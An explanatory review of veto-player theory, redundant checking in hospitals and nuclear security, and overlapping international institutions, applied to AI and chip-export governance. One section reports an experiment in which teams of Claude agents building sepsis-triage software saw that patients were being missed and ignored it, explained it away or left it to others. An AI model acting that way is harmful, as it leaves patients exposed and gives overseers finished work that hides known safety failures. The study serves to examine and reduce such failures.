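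The effect was modest. Ganghof reads the results as showing that the most divided government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. Without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, the relationship is no longer statistically significant. Three of the four held office for a very long time and so had longer to pass laws.

Other researchers have tested whether veto players preserve whatever they inherit, which is closer to what the model predicts. Robert Franzese found that among rich countries with many veto players, those with high debts kept running high deficits, as Italy did, while those with low debts kept deficits low, as Switzerland did. Countries with single-party governments could change course in either direction. Daniel Treisman compared 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal systems preserved low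 inflation in the developed world and high inflation in the developing world. Tsebelis sees these results as evidence against a rival theory in which many veto players cause overspending because none of them will make the first sacrifice, since Switzerland should then have had large deficits.

Evidence from single countries is mixed. *Divided We Govern*, David Mayhew's 1991 study of the United States, found no significant difference in the number of major laws passed when one party controlled the government and when control was split. Tsebelis answers that the filibuster makes cross-party support necessary in both cases. *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010), a study of significant domestic laws in Ireland from 1949 to 2000, reports that Irish parties and institutions conflict with the theory's basic tenets.

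### Too few vetoes and too many

If stability and flexibility are both useful, a moderate number of veto players may be best. MacIntyre (2001) made this case in *Institutions and Investors*, using the Asian financial crisis as evidence. MacIntyre argued that investors fear both a government that cannot deliver a reform it has promised and one that nobody can stop from reversing itself. The risk to investors should therefore follow a U-shaped curve, high when either very few actors or many hold vetoes and lower in between.

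MacIntyre compared four countries using investment, capital inflows and economic growth between 1996 and 1998.

| Country | Veto authority | Reversal of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Most concentrated | Extreme |
| Malaysia | Concentrated | Severe |
| Philippines | Intermediate | Least severe, though still dramatic |
| Thailand | Widely dispersed | Severe |

The pattern fits the curve, but Thailand is the only case showing that too many vetoes do harm. MacIntyre acknowledges that with so few cases "nothing can be strongly demonstrated here". The outcome measured is also how investors behaved, and investors may dislike a policy that serves the public well. Still, MacIntyre identifies a drawback of concentrated power that someone who simply prefers fast updating would miss.

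Other researchers doubt that more vetoes always make reform harder. Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, showed that an additional veto player can make change more likely if all the veto players want to move in the same direction and the newcomer controls the agenda. For example, if the rule is at 9 on the line and the veto players are at 7 and 8, the player at 8 would propose 8. If a player at 4 joins with the right to propose, that player would propose a rule just above 7, which the other two would accept.

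A second mechanism involves lobbying. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2010) presents a model in which veto players weaken special interests that would profit from a half-finished or inefficient reform, presumably because such a group has more people to win over. The model also implies that a country with several veto players is less likely to undo a reform it has adopted. The paper reports supporting evidence from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. A later paper, *Post-communist Transition As a Critical Juncture*, reports that the number of veto players in post-communist countries in the early 1990s consistently predicts the quality of their institutions over the next 25 years.

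These countries were leaving central planning, so it was fairly clear which direction counted as reform. AI regulation has no agreed direction. The lobbying mechanism may apply better to AI, because a company seeking an exemption has to persuade more people if more people can refuse it.

### Whether stability and adaptability conflict

*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010), an Inter-American Development Bank paper, challenges the theory's implication that a country that can commit to its policies will struggle to adapt them. The paper defines a policy as adaptable if it responds properly to changed conditions, and as stable if it does not change for other reasons, such as a new coalition taking office. Under these definitions, a policy can be both adaptable and stable.

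Their first model has three political actors and two periods. The actors' favourite policies form an equilateral triangle, and each actor's loss is the squared distance between the policy and that actor's favourite. Those in power in the first period can lock the policy so that nobody can change it in the second, when conditions will have shifted unpredictably.

Suppose the sides of the triangle are 6 units long and two actors chosen at random hold vetoes in each period. If the policy stays open, each actor has a two-thirds chance of holding a veto and losing 9, and a one-third chance of not holding one and losing 27, so the expected loss is 15. If the two current veto players lock in their own compromise, each expects to lose 9 plus the damage from a policy that no longer fits, so they will lock it unless they expect the damage to exceed 6. When all three actors always hold vetoes, each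 expects to lose 12 with an open policy and 12 plus the damage with a locked one, so they never lock it. More veto players make policy more adaptable here because no actor risks being excluded. Fast-moving technology would also discourage locking, since it raises the expected damage.

The second model repeats indefinitely. In each period, some group needs a shared budget most, and everyone gains a little if that group gets it. Whoever controls the agenda may try to keep the money instead, but has to buy the consent of the other veto players. The more veto players there are, the less the agenda setter gains from keeping the money, and the easier it is to sustain cooperation.

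Both results depend on assumptions that make the inherited rule easier to replace. In the first model, veto players in the second period move an unlocked policy to the centre of their new preferences, even if the old policy lies between those preferences and the move makes one player worse off. In the second, everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree, so no one can fall back on the old rule. The authors leave for later work the version in which last year's policy is this year's default. That version is closer to AI rules, where a party that likes the existing rule can keep it by refusing to negotiate.

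Tommasi and colleagues also compared stability and adaptability across countries. They measured stability with an index of economic freedom, business surveys and expert ratings, and adaptability with expert ratings of how well governments respond to problems. After controlling for income, region and legal origin, they found a correlation of 0.11 between the two across 117 countries, which was not statistically significant. Three measures of veto players were each associated with higher adaptability across 130 to 145 countries, depending on the controls. They then replaced the adaptability ratings with a more objective measure, whether government spending rises in booms and falls in recessions when it should do the opposite. After controlling for region and legal origin, they found that veto players made no significant difference to this measure.

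The expected trade-off doesn't seem to show up across countries, and the apparent benefit of more vetoes may come from the ratings, because experts who think well of a government may score it highly on everything. The measures of veto players are also a problem. One comes from an index by Witold Henisz, who assumed what political actors want instead of observing it. In Jahn's comparison of rich democracies, two versions of that index correlate at only 0.40 and 0.19 with Tsebelis's measure, and Jahn considers it invalid to use one scholar's measure to test the other's theory.

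### Who counts as a veto player, and what they want

Ganghof's objections apply to most of this literature. Researchers have to decide who holds a veto, and if they are flexible, they can nearly always find a veto player who explains the result. When a British government with a secure majority made large concessions on pension reform, Giuliano Bonoli made the case fit the theory by treating parts of the executive as separate veto players. Ganghof suggests that ministers might instead have learned more about how the reform would hurt them. Tsebelis's use of the filibuster to explain Mayhew's result has a better basis, because the Senate's rules are public, but it also makes the theory fit by changing the number of veto players after the fact.

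Tsebelis expects courts to be absorbed by the parties that appoint judges, since those parties will choose judges with similar views. German taxation shows why courts are a difficult case. Both the parties and the constitutional judges believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties favoured exceptions because they also had to balance budgets and please voters. The judges had to find a legally defensible position and insisted on equality. The court became an important veto player in taxation even though its judges shared the parties' aims.

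The available data rarely show what veto players want from a particular law. Tsebelis's labour study relied mainly on experts' placement of parties on a general left–right scale, and treated those positions as fixed. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, readers would have blamed the scale and kept the veto player theory. The test's success therefore does little to confirm the theory. Ganghof regards the theory as a coherent framework that needs further assumptions before it can be tested.

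Preferences can also change when a researcher needs them to stay constant. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger studied how other rich countries responded, and found smaller cuts where there was more than one veto player. But left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, even though the Senate could have vetoed them in Australia. Ganghof infers that finance ministers had changed their minds about how high rates would affect their economies. If ministers in different countries had come to agree, rival parties within each country probably had too, and the number of veto players would no longer matter. Ganghof reports evidence that it did stop mattering.

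The same could happen with AI. If a serious accident moved the veto players from positions 2, 4 and 7 to 6, 6.5 and 7, the range of rules that nobody can change would shrink from five points to one, without any reform of the legislature.

Jahn has answered part of the criticism with a new index. It draws party positions from election manifestos, so they can change over time, and it adds the United States and Greece, which Tsebelis left out. It also uses Swiss data for Switzerland, for which Tsebelis substituted Finnish party positions. The new index correlates at just under 0.6 with the old one. These data are better, but they still place parties on a broad scale and provide little information about their views on any one regulation.

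### Vetoes that nobody uses

Many veto players seldom block anything, which is the puzzle in the title of König and Junge's *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* (2010). One explanation is absorption, as when a French president's own party controls parliament and the president has little reason to refuse its measures. Another is that governments adjust their proposals in advance. Jahn cites research on Germany's upper house, which makes modest use of formal interventions although many bills take its likely objections into account. A low number of recorded vetoes would then understate its influence.

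Ganghof adds that politicians care about office as well as policy. An opposition party may reject a small policy improvement because the government would get the credit, while a junior coalition partner may accept a slightly worse policy to stay in power. Ganghof represents this with a sacrifice ratio, which is how far from its favourite rule a player will go, divided by how far the existing rule is from that favourite. In the basic model the ratio is 1, so if the existing rule is at 9 and a player's favourite is at 7, the player accepts anything from 5 to 9. With a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only rules from 5.8 to 8.2. With a ratio of 1.5, it accepts anything from 4 to 10, including some rules it likes less than the existing one.

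Two bodies with the same legal power can obstruct to very different degrees. Small parties have usually held the balance of power in the Australian Senate since 1962. They have no realistic chance of forming a government, so they gain little by making one fail, and they fear a reputation for obstruction. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) similarly argue that institutions with equal formal vetoes differed systematically in how much they constrained governments in 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015.

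An absence of vetoes can also mean complete deadlock. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch) models groups that must develop a policy before anyone can vote on it. When the veto players are moderate, groups on both sides develop policies. As the veto players become more extreme, first one side stops and then the other does too. An observer would then see no vetoes, just as in a legislature where everyone agrees.

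### From labour laws to AI rules

*Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform*, which studies the transformation of telecommunications in OECD countries, is the closest of these tests to technology regulation. It replaces the usual count of significant laws with a multidimensional measure and concludes that the model's simplicity, one of its great advantages, is also its weakness.

Neither kind of measure shows whether people comply with a restriction. Tsebelis counted labour laws, so the count did not change when an employer ignored the limit on working hours. A chip control that stays the same for five years would count as stable policy whether it stopped every smuggler or none. A count of laws would also exclude both of the Commerce Department's rewrites in 2026, because Congress passed neither.

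The results are more useful for judging whether a national legislature will act. They give some support to the expectation that veto players with distant policy positions will pass fewer major laws, though less than the theory's reputation suggests. The labour study counted laws regardless of which way they moved policy, so what fewer laws would mean for AI depends on what happens without them. In the United States, without new laws, chip exports would still require federal licensing and model releases would not.

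## Experiments on adding a second checker

The effect of an extra reviewer is hard to measure in a licensing office, which may never learn which of its approvals were mistakes. It is easier to measure in hospitals, which can count medication errors dose by dose, and in simulations, where researchers can plant errors. The results are relevant to transaction vetoes, where the case for multiple layers depends on reviewers judging independently.

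Two reviewers can fail to be independent in several ways. The second may copy the first one's answer. Either may take less care, believing the other will catch a mistake. Both may judge carefully but rely on the same false document.

### Copying the first nurse's answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a dose before a patient receives it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) writes that American hospitals adopted the practice in the 1960s, borrowing the idea of redundancy from engineering. Westbrook, who directs a health-systems research centre at Macquarie University in Australia, wants hospitals to drop the requirement.

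The evidence for double-checking was thin for a long time. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses in three geriatric wards and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. It relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so both figures are probably far too low.

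Westbrook's group then observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in a Sydney hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did one for 36 of them, or 1 percent. Another 92.5 percent got a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other what to expect, and the rest got an incomplete check or none.

The mandatory checks made no measurable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. Errors included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

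Copying doesn't explain everything, though. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that one nurse could give alone, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for the doses they checked, even though only seven of the checks were independent. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure of something. A colleague who comes to settle a doubt may check more carefully than one who has to sign for every dose.

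*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study in children's units that required two signatures, describes primed checks as "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free second nurse all made double-checking harder. They also warn that researchers often count a documented second check as compliance, whether or not it was independent. Signatures from four departments on a licence would be equally weak evidence that each department had made its own judgement.

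### Relying on the other nurse

In a randomised simulation trial, Westbrook's group put 82 nurses into pairs and gave them medicines with planted errors. In one part of the session, a single nurse checked the medicines alone. In the other, both nurses in a pair checked them and had to do so separately. The last column of the table shows what two nurses would catch if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, a single nurse missed 33.7 percent of errors, so two would both miss 0.337², or 11.4 percent.

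| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Caught by two checking separately | Expected from two if fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the expected improvement. Two reviewers who made identical judgments in half of all cases and independent judgments in the rest would do about as well. Some of the shortfall may come from errors that are hard for anyone to spot. But the trial also found social loafing, a drop in individual effort when people share a task. Less experienced nurses caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Their results as pairs appeared to fall from 73 to 67 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

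Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure must refer to individual nurses, because the pairs caught more errors overall. The trial is therefore better evidence for independent checking than the article suggests, although nurses told the researchers that such checks were not feasible on busy wards.

An American children's intensive care unit went further and dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, researchers found no increase in reported errors, length of stay or deaths. Staff reports miss many errors, but this study came from outside Westbrook's group, which also contributed to the 2019 review.

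The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, defends selective double-checking in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. Elsewhere ISMP cites studies in which independent checks caught up to 95 percent of errors, compared with 77.7 percent in the trial. It also concedes that hospitals overuse manual checks and that these checks are a weak safeguard on their own. ISMP and Westbrook disagree fairly little in practice, since Westbrook also wants nurses to call for a second check when they judge that a dose needs one.

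### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. The argument rests on organisational theory and past cases rather than measurements of guard performance. Each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, and one traitor could disable the whole force, a common-cause failure. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to respond. An organisation that feels better protected may become overconfident and take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

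The danger from a traitor applies poorly to licensing. Where every department must approve a shipment, one corrupt official can't release it alone, though they could tell the applicant what the other departments are looking for. The danger from shirking applies more directly, and the effect of adding a checker then depends heavily on how much people shirk.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) varies the numbers in Sagan's model, in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

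| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, the third guard slightly weakens the force, and the sixth makes it useless. If each new guard instead reduces effectiveness by only 5 percent, every added guard helps. Bunn found this proportional version more plausible, because many sites employ large forces and the people who run them evidently don't think effectiveness collapses after a few guards. But nobody had published data on the true rate.

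Adding people can also improve how each person performs. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, and it would have enough people to ensure that no one works alone on critical tasks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a security force and finds support for Sagan's points about common-cause failure and shirking, but not for his point about overcompensation. The simulation's results depend on what its author assumes about guards, so they can't supply the missing data.

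### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can have software agents repeat the same job dozens of times with different arrangements of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching 95 percent would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on the test data, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught.

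| Claude model | Single agent compared with team | Team with a safety lead compared with ordinary team |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 points | +78.9 points |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 |

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished software on real data, noticed that patients were missing, and tried to fix the problem. Agents in teams did these things less often. They tended to keep to their own part of the program, and some who saw the problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on average than teams. Controlling for the three behaviours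 reduced the difference to 3.9 points.

In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished, which is the remedy that most resembles an extra veto point. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these consistently closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

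Naming one coder as safety lead raised the score by 26.4 points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 31.8 points, and only this combination worked reliably across the models. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file, while a reviewer could only approve one part or send it back. In licensing, the closest equivalent would be an office responsible for where the chips end up, with the power to investigate and impose conditions, not just approve or refuse licenses.

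A second task gave weaker support. The agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, and single agents scored 12.4 points higher on safety than teams. The same three behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of that difference, which was not statistically significant. Adding a safety lead alone raised the teams' score by a negligible 1.5 points, and adding a lead with a written specification raised it by 8.5. Teams noticed harmful results in only about 7 percent of ordinary runs, compared with 27 percent in the sepsis task.

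In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as getting around sanctions. Another model judged how ethical the proposals were. With Opus 4.1, it rated teams' proposals below a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ratings above the single agent's.

Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so they can conclude that naming a lead caused the difference in the sepsis score. The 84 percent figure is less certain, because they observed rather than assigned whether agents tested and fixed the software. They also designed the experiment so that a higher safety score meant higher treatment costs. The experiment therefore shows that teams tolerated more missed cases, but not that their software was worse once the cost of unnecessary treatment is counted.

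### Errors that both checkers inherit

The hospital studies and the agent experiments provide little evidence about shared false information. The Sydney observers counted a dose as correct if it matched the prescription and the instructions for giving it. If a doctor had prescribed the wrong drug and both nurses had followed the order, the observers would have recorded no error. The agents in a team and the single agent all used the same model, with the same blind spots, so comparing them could not show what a different model would have noticed.

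This gap matters for export licences, where one forged statement can mislead every department. Even a lead office would not expose the forgery without its own source of information.

### Whether ministries check each other harder

The paired nurses both wanted their patient to get the right medicine, and the agents had no conflicting goals, but ministries often have goals that conflict. A trade ministry that wants exports and a defence ministry that fears their military use each have reasons to look for flaws in the other's case, so they may rely on each other less than nurses do.

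The Cato Institute (2013) recounts that the US Navy and Air Force denigrated each other's nuclear delivery systems while they were competing, but stopped when the competition diminished in the 1960s. This is a single episode from a policy paper that favours a smaller arsenal, but it suggests that agencies scrutinise each other only while they are rivals. A president who wants a deal could quickly end the rivalry between departments. Rivals are also selective in what they check, since a defence ministry has more reason to look for false approvals than for false refusals.

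Other differences suggest that ministries would do worse than nurses as second checkers. The simulation trial gave nurses 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, which was enough to keep them alert. Dangerous export applications are presumably much rarer, and Bunn notes that people who guard against very rare events can become complacent. Junior nurses sometimes hesitate to question a senior colleague, and a small office may likewise hesitate to question a powerful department.

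Bunn proposed using data from mock attacks on nuclear sites to settle the argument about guards. A licensing authority could run a similar test by adding fake applications with deliberate faults to its queue. By showing other departments' approvals to only some reviewers, it could measure how much each approval weakens the next check.

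## Studies of overlapping international institutions

A dispute between US departments over a chip licence can go up to the President, but no higher authority can settle a conflict between the rules of two international institutions. Political scientists have studied overlapping international institutions since the early 2000s, mainly in trade, the environment, security and refugee policy. Their case studies show what governments do when several bodies claim authority over one subject, as several now do over AI.

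### Five sets of rules for seeds

For most of history, nobody owned a plant's genes, and anyone could take a seed or a cutting. During the twentieth century, governments replaced this principle of common heritage with national ownership of wild plants and private rights over improved ones. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) traces the change through five sets of international rules. A 1961 convention protects the breeders of new plant varieties. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization has sponsored agreements on plant genes, and a network of crop research centres runs international gene banks. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement covers intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity covers conservation and the sharing of profits from genetic resources.

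Raustiala and Victor called this arrangement a regime complex, a set of partially overlapping institutions that govern one subject without an agreed hierarchy. A decision in one forum doesn't automatically bind the others. The WTO may carry more political weight than the biodiversity convention, but the two have equal status in international law.

Negotiators in a regime complex always have to deal with existing rules. When governments negotiated the TRIPS rules on plants in the late 1980s, breeders already had one set of rules and the FAO had a conflicting one. Governments could not agree on patents for plant varieties, so they required each country to protect them with either patents or an "effective sui generis system", meaning a scheme of its own design, and promised to review the clause after four years. By contrast, the negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol had no earlier rules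 on ozone-depleting chemicals to work around, and they set precise limits with timetables.

### How governments use the overlap

A government that expects to lose in one body can take its case to another, a practice called forum shopping. Developing countries dominated the FAO, and in 1983 they obtained a declaration there that all plant genetic resources, including varieties bred by companies, were common heritage. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger intellectual property rights. Mostly the same governments belonged to the WTO and the biodiversity convention, but they sent trade ministers to the WTO and environment ministers to the convention, and the two bodies produced diverging rules.

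Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish forum shopping, or seeking a favourable decision on one problem, from regime shifting, or moving an issue to a friendlier body to change the wider rules. In the same collection, Laurence Helfer describes how developing countries, after being outmanoeuvred on patents in the WTO, encouraged the World Health Organization to issue statements on balancing patents against public health. They then cited those statements in the WTO to negotiate exceptions. They secured more flexibility than American and European patent holders may have wanted, but did not fundamentally loosen TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement.

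A government can also create a contradiction between agreements on purpose. The biodiversity convention includes language that could make patents subordinate to environmental and development goals, contrary to TRIPS. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency and see it as a way to force a renegotiation. Contradictory rules also let governments choose which obligation to obey. Alexander Betts found that European states set up separate forums on migration, where they could treat a person fleeing persecution as an economic migrant and so avoid their duties under refugee law.

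Sometimes one institution defers to another instead. Governments negotiating a protocol on trade in genetically engineered goods bargained at length over a savings clause, a provision meant to protect WTO rules from any inconsistency with the new text. Lawyers still debate whether such clauses work. Deference can also be informal. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the WTO.

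Nobody knows how common these tactics are. Christina Davis, another contributor to Alter and Meunier's collection, suggests that governments may have fewer chances to choose a forum than scholars imagine. Alter and Meunier expect overlap to matter little when governments agree.

### Extra exits and extra vetoes

In most of these cases, a government that disliked one body's decision went to another body. Because the institutions worked in parallel, the overlap let governments bypass a body but gave no one an additional veto.

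The same can happen with permission to buy chips. Suppose a buyer can apply in a strict country or a lenient one, and the two decide independently. The strict country has the three independent reviewers in series described earlier. The lenient country has a single reviewer, who approves half of dangerous transfers and 95 percent of harmless ones. These rates are invented.

| Relation between the two countries | Dangerous transfers approved | Harmless transfers refused |
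|---|---|---|
| Only the strict country can approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Either country's approval is enough | 50.4% | 1.4% |
| Each country honours the other's refusals | 0.4% | 30.7% |

If either country's approval is enough, adding a fourth reviewer in the strict country lowers the share of dangerous transfers only from 50.4 to 50.1 percent. An agreement to honour each other's refusals lowers it to 0.4 percent, because the buyer then needs both countries' consent, but harmless buyers also fail far more often. An agreement to accept each other's approvals would have the opposite effect, since the buyer would again need only one. Whether deference strengthens a restriction therefore depends on whether countries defer to each other's refusals or approvals. Governments have tried to coordinate export licences through bodies such as CoCom, which operated during the Cold War, and its successor,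 the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Some international approvals do work in series. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, mention the US agreement to supply nuclear technology to India, which had not joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The agreement required difficult domestic negotiations in both countries and new arrangements with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. India could not bypass the group by turning to a friendlier forum, presumably because the group's members controlled much of what India wanted to buy.

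Overlap makes it easier to add rules but harder to make them consistent. A government blocked by a veto in one body can create another body and add its rule there. But the new body can't repeal the old body's rules, so making the rules consistent requires agreement in every institution.

The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting refrigerants with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to reduce such gases. As Cihon and colleagues recount, governments resolved the contradiction only with the Kigali Amendment, adopted in 2016.

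The gene banks had a similar problem after the biodiversity convention gave states control over their plants' genes in 1992. The banks had always shared their samples freely, and at first they ignored the new rules, which angered developing countries. The banks then tried to separate samples collected before and after 1992, but this was expensive, and modern crops descend from dozens of strains of different origins. It took about a decade to reach a settlement, a 2002 treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool and required companies that profit from the pool to pay into a fund.

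### The case for a loose system

Keohane and Victor defend regime complexes mainly by describing what went wrong with the alternative. The UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol were meant to form one comprehensive system, but they had rule vetoes of their own. For years the convention had no formal voting procedure, because adopting one required unanimous consent and oil-exporting countries refused. Kazakhstan tried for more than a decade to join the countries that could take part in Kyoto's carbon markets, but the treaty's procedures kept it out. Keohane and Victor think admitting Kazakhstan would have served the treaty's purpose.

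The central system also struggled to correct mistakes. The Kyoto Protocol gave companies credits for low-emission investments in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real emission reductions, but governments found the scheme very hard to fix because so many interests had a say.

Keohane and Victor argue that a looser arrangement has two potential advantages. It is flexible across issues, because countries can join different agreements instead of accepting or rejecting a single package. It is also adaptable over time, because some parts can change while others are stuck, and governments can try several approaches and keep those that work. In 2009 the G20 group of large economies agreed to reduce fossil-fuel subsidies while the main climate talks were making little progress. Some studies conclude that the Montreal Protocol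 did more than the Kyoto Protocol to limit warming gases, although its purpose was to protect the ozone layer.

These cases show that action outside a central institution is possible, but they are weaker evidence that overlap speeds up learning. The G20 agreement was only a promise, and the Montreal Protocol was a focused treaty with precise targets, so its success isn't clear evidence for loose coordination.

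Keohane and Victor accept that fragmented institutions can produce gridlock, new veto points and a race to the bottom. They offer six criteria for telling a good regime complex from a bad one:

- Coherence: the parts support each other.
- Accountability: outsiders can judge and sanction those in charge.
- Effectiveness: the rules are appropriate and people follow them.
- Determinacy: it is clear what the rules require.
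- Sustainability: the arrangement would survive all but large shocks.
- Epistemic quality: the rules fit scientific knowledge and can change with it.

They judged that the climate institutions of 1997 to 2008 did poorly on all six. They think a good comprehensive system would be better but consider it politically out of reach. In lecture slides with the same title, Keohane (2010) advised governments to "make the best of a bad situation". A reader who thinks a strong central treaty is achievable could accept nearly all of their evidence and still prefer the treaty.

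### Who gains from complexity

Governments with more money and staff can attend more meetings, hire better lawyers and threaten more credibly to leave. Daniel Drezner argued in 2013 that complexity therefore brings world politics closer to a contest of power. With a single institution, governments know which rules to follow, feel some obligation to follow them and can see who breaks them. When several sets of rules compete, these effects weaken and a strong state has more freedom to choose among the rules. *The power and peril of international regime complexity* (Drezner 2009) was more cautious, concluding that the effects on powerful actors "remain open to debate".

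The argument fits only some cases. The United States led most successful attempts to move an issue between forums, according to research that Cihon and colleagues cite. But developing countries used the World Health Organization to strengthen their position on patents, and the European Parliament, which had no role in WTO negotiations, added human rights conditions to bilateral trade agreements by using its power to approve or reject them.

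Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, reviewed 15 years of this research and found "no unidirectional effect". They argue that overlap can bring in new resources and allow experiments, but can also leave some problems outside every institution's mandate and help officials shift blame from one institution to another. They add that scholars have mapped overlapping institutions but have done much less to show how they affect outcomes. The review draws on theories and case studies and does not estimate an average effect.

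A more recent article, *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025), argues that the effects of overlap depend on why actors turn it into open conflict. If that is right, the number of bodies working on AI is a weak predictor of how well they will restrain dangerous uses, and the motives of the governments using them matter more.

### Whether to centralise AI governance

Cihon and colleagues applied this literature to AI. They used historical cases of earlier institutions, and no statistics, to assess the likely effects of putting AI under one international body. They argue that a central body would have more political power and would spare poorer countries and campaign groups from having to follow many forums. But it would be slow to create, might fail to adapt and could deter powerful states from joining.

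Their example of slowness comes from trade. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 with 125 parties, took 91 months to achieve a 38 percent cut. The larger number of parties probably slowed the talks, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the later round also covered new subjects, including the TRIPS rules on plants.

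The 2015 Paris climate agreement illustrates how domestic vetoes can weaken an international rule. Negotiators expected opposition in the US Senate, so they chose a structure with few legal obligations, which the President could accept without Senate approval. A central AI treaty with strict duties would face the same obstacle.

The paper's argument about brittleness resembles Landau's case for redundancy. If one central body fails, everything under it fails, whereas a decentralised system collapses only if all its parts fail at once. As with reviewers, this depends on the parts failing independently. Cihon and colleagues point out that a few places supply most of the computing power and expertise. One large country could disable several AI bodies at once by withdrawing its cooperation.

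They conclude that a well-designed central body could be an improvement but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", so governments should watch how the existing bodies develop before choosing between the two models.

The Global Partnership on AI shows how states can get around a veto by moving talks to another institution. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it in the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The partnership began in 2020 with 15 founding countries. By early 2024 it had produced no binding rules and, according to *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024), had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful measures.

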